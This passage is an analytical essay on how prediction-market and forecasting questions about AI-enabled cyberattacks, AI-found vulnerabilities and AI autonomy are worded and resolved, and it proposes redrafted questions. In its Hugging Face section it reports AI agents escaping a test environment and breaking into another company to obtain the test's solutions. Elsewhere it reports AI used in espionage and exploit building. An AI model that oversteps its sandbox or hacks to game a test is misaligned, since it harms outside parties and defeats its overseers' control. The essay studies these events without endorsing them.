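The background text of the infrastructure question, which Manifold reproduces, lists attacks that did not involve AI. In 2021 ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline for several days and caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States. In 2022 another ransomware attack disrupted parts of England's National Health Service for weeks. Both would have counted as "major" under the LLM question if an LLM had played an important part. Ordinary ransomware could therefore qualify, and the question's resolution depended almost entirely on the AI's role.

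The $10 million condition is harder to apply because the criteria don't define damage, which could include a ransom, lost sales, the value of stolen data or the cost of rebuilding systems. Victims rarely publish any of these figures. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a threshold a thousand times higher when it asked forecasters about worms that cause at least $10 billion in damage.

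### Who can tell that an LLM mattered

Victims usually see only emails, malicious files and server logs, not the tools the attackers used. A trader on the Manifold market asked whether mass phishing would count if LLMs wrote more emails than a small team of people could. The February 2026 copy of the page shows no reply, and the criteria don't settle the question.

If phishing did count, a phishing email that forced a hospital to close its emergency department would meet the damage condition, but the hospital could not reliably show that a model wrote the email. Because the criteria default to No, the question would resolve the same way if LLM use was hidden as it would if no LLM was used. As with the GPT-5.3-Codex market, a No means only that nobody reported a qualifying event.

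Because the infrastructure question uses the phrase "widely attributed", the resolver doesn't have to find out what the attackers did. If governments and the press mostly blamed an AI, the answer would be Yes even if they were wrong. The resolver would still have to decide how many of them must blame an AI for the attack to count as "widely attributed".

As with the Codeforces question, a dispute would have affected a conditional forecast. In *LLM cyberattack/virus/worm before 2025?*, Metaculus asked 28 people to forecast NVIDIA's share price with and without an LLM attack.

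### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, and Claude did most of the rest.

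Claude's role was important by any reading. But Anthropic reported stolen data and no deaths, shutdowns or costs, so the answer under the 2023 wording is No. A large technology company or bank could easily spend $10 million investigating and repairing a break-in, though, and if a victim had published such a figure, the answer would have been Yes for the same attack.

The question then open in Gary Marcus's Metaculus Community would probably have resolved the opposite way. On its title alone, the answer is Yes, because the title sets no damage figure and Anthropic called the campaign a large-scale cyberattack.

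A Manifold market that expired at the start of 2025 had defined both terms. "Large scale" meant a cost of more than $10 million, added up across all targets of the same system, and an LLM had to do most of the technical work. The espionage campaign would easily meet the second requirement. Adding up costs across targets would also have made $10 million easier to reach, although someone would still have had to report those costs.

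Anthropic had unusually good evidence because it could see what the hackers asked Claude to do. It can't see what people ask other companies' models to do, and nobody would have seen the hackers' requests if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers. The public has to rely on Anthropic's account. The day after publication, the company corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second.

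### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day that Google believed AI had helped them find and exploit. Google warned the software's developer, who fixed the flaw.

Nobody reported any damage, so the question would resolve No under the 2023 wording. People could still dispute whether an attack occurred. Google's summary describes the criminals as "using" the exploit but also says Google "may have prevented its use". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say*, the developer fixed the flaw before the hackers could deploy the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with successful use, which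 leaves open whether they had tried to use it.

The evidence for AI's role was also indirect. Google had "high confidence" that a language model was involved because the attack code looked like a model's work, with textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google also said that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw. As with the CVE credits for flaws found by defenders, the public record doesn't show how people and the model divided the work.

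Outsiders couldn't check Google's account because the company withheld the names of the group, the software and the AI model. Google described the discovery only as "recent", so a resolver could not have told whether it happened before or after a deadline in the preceding weeks.

An outside tracker would not have helped much. The title of the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), calls the plan "major", which could have misled a resolver who relied on headlines instead of the damage conditions.

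### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, and that it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

AI's role in this attack is beyond dispute only because OpenAI admitted it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concluded from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous agent had run the attack, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the model five days later, according to ElcomSoft, a security software company. If criminals had been responsible, the victim's interpretation of its own logs might have been the only evidence that AI was involved.

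The 2023 wording would cause a dispute over the damage. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories among what the agents reached. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it reported no shutdown and no cost. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI describing a "platform-level compromise", which most people would call major. On the published facts, however, the question would resolve No under its criteria. Someone arguing for Yes would need a credible estimate that the response cost $10 million.

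OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, but this wouldn't matter, since the criteria don't require intent.

The self-replication question would also resolve No. Hugging Face described a swarm of agents spread over many temporary computing environments, but running many agents doesn't require copying the model. Metaculus later asked, in *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"*, whether the agents had taken any of OpenAI's model weights. In September 2026, the forecast from 14 people was 7%. The requirement for confirmation matters because OpenAI is the company best placed to confirm a theft.

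The OECD monitor's entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), puts the break-in on July 22, whereas Dubach dates the agents' recorded actions to July 9 to 13. A question with a July 15 deadline would resolve differently depending on which source the resolver used.

Another group of questions fits this event much better because they ask about access instead of damage. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had a deadline at the end of 2024 and a forecast of 5%, and it resolved No. Manifold's copy of a version with the same title, which runs to 2033, stood at 88% in April 2025. The background defines "independently" as without human guidance. A trader holding No could object that OpenAI had told its agents to pursue advanced attacks, but Yes is the better answer because nobody had told them to attack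 Hugging Face.

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks when an AI will reach systems "outside its designated environment", and does not use the word "independently". The Hugging Face incident clearly qualifies, so the question should resolve to July 2026 at the latest. In November 2025 the median forecast was November 2028, with a 75% chance of a date after April 2027.

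The Manifold market that runs to 2045 would be harder to settle. It counts only a deployed system, "not just a lab demo", and an internal test that breaks into a real company is not clearly either one. It also counts only access to systems that somebody restricted because misuse could cause serious harm. The stolen solutions might meet that condition if they included working attack code.

### Google's report of November 2026

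*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares software before and after an update, works out which flaw the update fixed, and attacks computers that haven't installed it. Google found the system on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Finding the system itself is much stronger evidence of AI's role than the style of a piece of code.

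The question would still resolve No under the 2023 wording because there is no damage figure. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, but Hugging Face had described its own break-in in July in almost the same words. Google's case involved hostile hackers, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as part of a test. In 2025, Anthropic had already described an attack as the first large-scale one "without substantial human intervention." A question on the date of the "first autonomous AI cyberattack" could therefore resolve to any of three dates up to 14 months apart, depending on how much human involvement it allowed and whether the attacker had to be malicious.

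### How later questions changed the wording

The RAND Forecasting Initiative replaced "important way" with a test that a resolver could apply in minutes. An attack met the test if credible reporting called it "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something similar. The criteria also counted AI-generated phishing, which answers the Manifold trader's question.

This makes the AI condition easy to meet. RAND's background text cites a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. The outcome therefore depended mainly on whether an attack was linked to a state and disrupted infrastructure. A government, a major security company or a similar body had to make the link. Attacks by criminals did not count, however much damage they did, and neither did purely precautionary shutdowns. None of the four events above would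 qualify, including Google's November case, in which the researchers named no group or state.

Question creators on Manifold mostly raised the damage threshold and required a closer link between the AI and the harm. The table compares RAND's question with Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* and *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, and with the market on serious damage to a major company.

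| Question | Harm required | Link to AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, state-backed attack | Disruption, such as a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss | Credible reports call it AI-enabled | 4%, resolved No |
| Manifold, loss of control in 2026 | Over $100 million | Directly attributable to the AI's uncontrolled behaviour | 25% (May 2026) |
| Manifold, $1 billion incident by the end of 2026 | $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million | Would not have happened without the AI | 25% (October 2025) |
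| Manifold, major company in 2026 | Over $1 billion, bankruptcy or a 50% fall in market value | The agent itself takes the harmful action | 21% (April 2026) |

Requiring that the incident "would not have happened" without AI is stricter than requiring that AI played an "important" role. The Hugging Face break-in meets the stricter test, since the attack would not have happened without the agents. The espionage campaign might not, because a state with enough skilled hackers could have attacked the same targets by hand, more slowly. All three Manifold markets also require a large, documented loss, which none of these events has produced.

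Questions about self-replication did not require damage. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required only that an AI spread along a chain of three computers, deploying itself from each to the next against the owner's wishes. It stood at 12% in December 2024, when the Metaculus question on self-replicating LLMs was at 0.5%. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* requires 50 devices, counts accidental releases and excludes AI that remains under human control. Its deadline is the end of 2029, and it stood at 82% in April 2025.

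State of AI, which tracks predictions about the field, has one that measures an attack's seriousness by the political response. It comes true only if the UN Security Council holds an emergency session, or NATO holds consultations, about a specific deepfake or AI agent attack. State of AI judged that Anthropic's espionage report did not meet this condition, because it led to congressional letters and agency briefings but no emergency debate. Such meetings leave a public record, so the condition is easy to check, but a damaging attack might not meet it if governments handled it quietly.

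Questions work worst when they leave the harm undefined. In May 2023, Metaculus (2023) asked when someone would first report "significant real-world harm" by an LLM agent like Auto-GPT, an early program that let a model work through tasks by itself. The median forecast was May 2024. In June 2025, two years after forecasting closed, the question was still unresolved.

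## What recurs across the questions, and how to word the next one

Faults in wording or administration spoiled the results of only a few questions, including the Auto-GPT one. More often, a fault could have caused a wrong answer or a long argument, but the facts were clear enough to prevent it. The table lists the questions whose outcome changed first, then those whose outcome was unaffected, then those still open in the newest copies.

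| Question | What caused trouble | Who decides | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates a model High on persuasion by end of 2025 | OpenAI dropped the category | AI Digest | N/A instead of No |
| Public release of "a model called Mythos" | Anthropic called its public model Fable | Kalshi | Stayed open, while a market on the same model tier resolved Yes |
| Number of CVE records in 2025 | Labels mixed up a total and an increase | Manifold creator | Each reading had a different winner |
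| Harm by an agent like Auto-GPT | "Significant real-world harm" | Metaculus staff | No result two years after forecasting closed |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, Harvard group's copy | Nobody came back to resolve it | Volunteer curator | No result after 16 months |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, survey version | OpenAI abolished the Medium level | AI Digest | None, because the rating came seven weeks earlier |
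| Best Cybench score by end of 2025 | Claude's 32 solved tasks out of 39, not 40 | AI Digest | 82% instead of 80%, with the same Manifold answer |
| Major attack that uses LLMs before 2025 | "In some important way" | Metaculus staff | None, resolved No |
| AI credited in a CVE by end of 2026 | "Credited" | Manifold creator, who holds Yes shares | Open: the original text favours No, the February 2026 clarification Yes |
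| System comparable to Mythos by end of 2026 | "Comparable", "widely available" | Manifold creator | Open, with a case for each answer |
| Claude Opus 4 scale model reaches 80% on Cybench | "Scale" | Community curator | Open, and the date could move by months |
| Codex model fixes a critical flaw in its own code | "Independently" | Manifold creator | Unknown, though the criteria probably led to No |

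Vague language explains only one of the first five rows. In the others, a company dropped a category or chose another brand name, a creator mislabelled the answers, or a volunteer forgot about a question. But most of the vaguely worded questions closed before any event tested the wording. Nobody had to decide what "in some important way" meant in 2024, because no reported attack met the damage conditions. In the markets on CVE credits and on Mythos, some real events now fall within the criteria and others fall outside them, so the wording will probably decide the result.

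Published accuracy figures tend to leave out such failures. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a set of Metaculus questions for testing AI forecasters. The set excludes questions that Metaculus had marked as ambiguous and those with fewer than 100 forecasts. These exclusions are sensible for testing a model, but they would also remove most of the hacking questions.

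### The faults that recur

"An AI system" can mean a model, the product that customers buy, the company that runs it, or people who use it as a tool. Astra may match Mythos as a model, while the public product refuses the same work. XBOW's staff checked every report before submission, and AUTOCRYPT's researchers won a contest by directing several agents. People did part of the work in each case, so the word "autonomously" doesn't separate them. Listing what people may do without disqualifying the AI is more useful.

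A question can also be about what happened or about what somebody wrote down. The CVE market was first about the written credit, and the February clarification made it about the discovery. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has reviewers ask which of the two an author wants to forecast. By default, Metaculus assumes the author wants the "true answer". An author who wants to forecast the written record has to specify which words count, since most of the CVE credits for Claude's finds read "using Claude".

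Sources that change or disappear caused the most visible problems. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert resolve 100 questions written by their AI system. The expert annulled three because a US government shutdown had stopped one source and the other two had never published the figure the question needed. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% of Metaculus questions historically.

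A source can also publish an error shortly before a question resolves. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, whose rules relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before resolution, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured. The market resolved Yes, and the institute later said the change was unapproved.

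Good-faith revisions cause a milder version of this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first listed the best score on OSWorld, the computer-use test, as 66.3%, and Epoch AI corrected it to 72.6% after publication. The criteria should therefore specify the date the resolver reads the source.

The choice of denominator or ranking can change a question's answer even when nobody disputes the facts, as with Claude's Cybench score and CAI's place at Hack The Box. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives an everyday example from markets on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations' readings often differ.

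A question needs to specify when its time window starts and ends, and which event has to fall inside it. The year in a CVE number can differ from the year the flaw was published. When OpenSSL published twelve flaws on January 27, 2026, ten had numbers beginning "CVE-2025", according to AISLE, whose system found them. A question about "2026 CVEs" could therefore count all twelve if it goes by publication date, or two if it goes by CVE number.

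No resolver in the table appears to have changed a result for profit. Resolvers who had no stake and no reason to act did more harm. For example, Metaculus's copy of the Cybench question still showed a forecast but no resolution in July 2026, half a year after the answer was known.

Three of the four AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used to resolve questions ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Those three would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

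### What the platforms advise

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* covers nearly all of these faults. Question writers should define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, give examples, decide edge cases in advance, and name backup sources in case the first stops publishing. The title should not misrepresent the criteria. Metaculus also recommends the "clairvoyance test", which it credits to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock: could someone who can see the future give a definite answer to the question? Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that has difficulty passing the test, and "comparable cyber capabilities" would have difficulty for the same reason.

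The checklist adds rules that several hacking questions break. It discourages tying one question's outcome to another's, as Manifold's market on the programming olympiad does. It also discourages questions that depend on somebody using particular words, unless the words are formal terms. OpenAI's "Medium" was a formal term, but "widely attributed" is not. People can also say the words on purpose, as Coinbase's chief executive did when he ended an earnings call by reading out terms that traders had bet he would use.

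Metaculus usually rejects questions that would reward someone for a harmful act, but makes exceptions where the public interest is clear. For example, a real-money market on whether an AI will shut down a hospital gives people holding Yes a reason to attack one. A question about a bug bounty ranking rewards legal work instead. Metaculus also treats details of technical vulnerabilities as a possible information hazard.

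Manifold's advice is shorter than Metaculus's and differs on whether to clarify criteria after a question opens. *What are some best practices when creating markets* tells creators to set clear boundaries for each answer. *Guidance for running a market* expects creators to clarify vague criteria while trading continues, and not to exploit technicalities on their own markets. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens because they could affect forecasts people have already made. Terminator2's ruling is the kind of clarification that Manifold expects and Metaculus tries to avoid.

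The law firm Steptoe similarly recommends that platforms rank their sources in advance and limit their own discretion. After Kalshi used its discretion to split the payout on a question about Cardi B's performance, a trader filed a complaint with the US regulator seeking about $3,700.

### What research shows about disputes

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether wording causes disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets. For 529,408 of them, the records show whether anyone formally challenged the outcome, and traders had challenged 1,634, or 0.31%. They compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same kind of source. Some features of the text went with more disputes:

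- Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules raised the odds of a dispute by 23%.
- Markets with any clause about edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those with none.
- Among markets that had such clauses, fuller coverage went with much lower odds.

In a separate analysis, markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of those that relied on a mechanical data feed.

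Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that creators add edge-case clauses when they already expect trouble, so the second finding may not be a reason to avoid such clauses. Their study can't separate this explanation from an effect of the clauses themselves, and they call all their results associations.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules and dates of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of them disputed, and asked them to predict which ones were disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording is not decisive and that disputes mostly come from outside events, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation.

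That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test shows that four models couldn't spot risky rules, but a risk can be real without being visible in individual cases. If the 23% figure holds at every grade level, rules that are five grades harder to read have about 2.8 times the odds of a dispute, which would raise the chance from 0.31% to about 0.9%. More than 99 of 100 such markets would still settle without a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same limit, since reviewing the riskiest 5% of markets would have caught only 27% of disputes.

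Both studies cover only Polymarket, where disputes are formal and money is at stake. Manifold and Metaculus don't keep a comparable public log of disputes, and a question with five traders may be resolved incorrectly without anyone objecting.

### Strict or loose criteria

The case for strict criteria is that loose ones change what a price measures. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Manifold market on how much of a 2022 commemorative day would pass before someone used a red button to take down the site's front page. The page went down within hours because a bug let unauthorised users press the button. A trader who sold at 10 to 20% would have expected to profit, but the organiser decided that this press didn't count and let the market continue. The market's creator later resolved it N/A. The post argues that traders in such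 a market are betting on how the resolver thinks, so the price carries little information about the world.

The 90% price on the CVE market fits that description, and the effect also occurs in real-money markets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders thought the rescue of a US fighter crew didn't meet the criteria. They had good information about the event but still lost, and a standard statistical test then classified them as unskilled.

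Loose wording also makes individual forecasts hard to interpret. An Astral Codex Ten reader, commenting on a question about an AI-created song, put the chance anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on how much human work the judges would allow. A published median would combine forecasts based on different readings without showing that the readings differed.

One argument for looser criteria is that clear questions can still give the wrong answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalls a Kalshi market on US student debt whose detailed rules required forgiveness by law or executive order. The government announced broad debt relief by another route, so traders who had correctly predicted relief lost. In a similar case in January 2026, Polymarket's rules defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, and the market resolved No after US forces bombed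 the country and captured its president.

Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such questions misaligned, meaning that what they literally ask differs from what they were meant to ask, and treats this as a separate problem from ambiguity. A proxy is acceptable if it closely tracks the thing people care about. *Systematizing Epistemics*, another LessWrong post, suggests wording questions to include close variants of an event, for example "a bill such as" a named one, because legislators may pass the same content under another number.

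People who resolve by the spirit of a question try to limit their own discretion. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* bases the spirit on what a reasonable participant would have understood at launch, so a market on whether someone ate a sandwich would exclude hot dogs. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi promises to seek a Yes or No that traders could reasonably have expected, and otherwise to pay out at the market price. Manifold staff who replied to the LessWrong post added that long criteria take effort to write and read, so strict standards mean fewer questions. But a Manifold engineer agreed that subjective judgement suits bets among friends better than questions with a large audience.

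The argument for strictness is stronger for hacking questions because the evidence usually comes from a company that benefits from a particular answer. A judge who follows the spirit of a question about autonomy has to decide how far to believe a company's press release. But a strict list will sometimes miss the event, as the student debt case shows. A reasonable compromise is to write strict conditions on evidence and add one sentence stating the question's purpose, which judges may use only when the conditions give no answer. The two invented drafts below follow this plan and use the backup sources and dated log of changes from Metaculus' *Question Template*.

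### An AI-credited CVE, redrafted

*Will AI agents at three or more organisations find at least ten CVE-listed flaws in 2027?*

1. Purpose: to learn whether AI agents at several organisations find real flaws without a person locating them. The judges use this sentence only where the rules below give no answer.
2. The CVE Program must publish each record between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC). The year inside the CVE number is irrelevant.
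3. Users could already install the affected version when the agent found the flaw. Contest systems and deliberately vulnerable programs do not count.
4. An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose its own next steps. It may run fuzzers and other tools. People may choose the software, supply access and general instructions, and check the result. A flaw does not count if a person or an outside report pointed to the faulty code first.
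5. By January 31, 2028, the CVE record, the maintainer's advisory or a public report by the finder must give the CVE number and describe what people did before and during the search. A credit such as "using Claude" is not enough alone.
6. Nobody had publicly reported the flaw when the agent found it. A later independent report changes nothing.
7. At least ten records must qualify, and the organisations that ran the agents must include three with no common owner.
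8. The judges read CVE.org on February 15, 2028. If it is unavailable, they use the US National Vulnerability Database, then the maintainers' advisories. They ignore records that the CVE Program has rejected.
9. Missing evidence counts as No. The question resolves N/A only if the CVE Program stops publishing records during 2027.
10. Three judges, named before the question opens, decide by majority. They do not trade on it or work for an AI developer. They log any clarification with its date, and it does not apply to records already published.

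If the same text had covered 2026, AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws would probably supply the ten records at once. Ten of the flaws have 2025 CVE numbers, but the publication rule would cover them. A person also reported one of the twelve, but 33 days after AISLE did, so it would still count. The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic credits to Mythos Preview would probably add a second organisation. OpenAI's finds in Artifactory could provide the third, but only with CVE numbers and an account of what people contributed. On the evidence described so far, that documentation is missing, so the answer would be No.

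The SQLite flaw Google reported in 2025 would not have counted in an earlier year either if, as seems likely, human analysts supplied the lead. The 28 Firefox flaws would also not count unless Anthropic described what the seven people did.

The draft question still depends on claims by companies that sell AI. AISLE writes that people act as "high-level pilots" for its system, and two judges could easily disagree about whether a pilot ever points to the faulty code. Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomously" is no more specific. An organisation's silence also counts as No, however good its agent is.

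The rule on earlier reports doesn't make clear whether an unexplained patch counts as a public report, and maintainers patched some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Adding "or patched" to the rule would fix this, but the judges would then have to search each program's change history. They would also have to notice when a model had recalled an old CVE from its training data, as Rival Security says happened with one Mythos find.

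Checking ten records would take over two hours at 13 minutes each, the time Bosse and colleagues needed for an average question. On Metaculus, the three judges would therefore have to be a Resolution Council. Manifold is more flexible. The creator of its question *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* trades and has a $1,000 side bet on the outcome, but promises to follow the votes of three judges agreed in advance.

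### A bounty ranking, redrafted

*Will an AI system rank first on HackerOne for any quarter of 2027?*

1. Purpose: to learn whether a system that finds flaws by itself can out-score every person and company on the site. The judges use this sentence only where the rules below give no answer.
2. The ranking is HackerOne's worldwide reputation ranking for one calendar quarter, with individual and business accounts combined and no filter by type of flaw or programme.
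3. The judges read it on May 31, August 31 and November 30, 2027, and February 29, 2028, for the quarter that ended two months earlier. They publish screenshots that show the date and the filters. Later changes to the ranking do not count.
4. By the reading date, the account's owner must have stated publicly that an AI system found at least 90% of the quarter's accepted reports, and must have listed what people did. People may choose programmes, enter login details and review reports before submission. They may not find flaws or work out how to exploit them.
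5. Companies must have accepted at least 50 of the account's reports from that quarter, by the owner's published count.
6. If HackerOne removes the combined view, the judges merge the individual and business rankings by points. If it stops ranking by reputation, the quarters already read stand. The question then resolves Yes if one of them qualified and N/A if none did.
7. Three judges decide under the same conditions as for the CVE question. They also may not work for HackerOne or for any company with an account on the ranking.

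XBOW's first place on the US ranking in June 2025 would not count, because the draft question covers the worldwide ranking. XBOW's mid-August claim about its worldwide rank for the second quarter comes closer to qualifying, and a check on August 31 would have been late enough to include it. The draft also allows the work that XBOW's staff did before and after the search. The question would resolve Yes if the ranking combined individuals and companies and XBOW had published a count of at least 50 accepted reports for that quarter alone.

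HACKBOX's claim about the "monthly overall rankings" would not affect the result, because the judges look at the ranking themselves. FireCompass would fail by a wide margin on both its rank and number of accepted reports.

The draft wording still gives no way to detect an AI that works under a person's name. A freelancer whose agent finds every flaw has no reason to announce it, so the question would resolve No even if that account led all year. It could also resolve No because the best systems had left, as XBOW did after getting its publicity.

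A company whose reviewers reject nine of every ten AI findings could also qualify, because the draft doesn't limit rejections. Requiring companies to publish their rejection rate would close that gap, but XBOW has never published its rate, so the question would have resolved No on the event that made people interested in the ranking. A second question about the rejection rate would avoid this, although it would probably resolve N/A unless a company published the figure.
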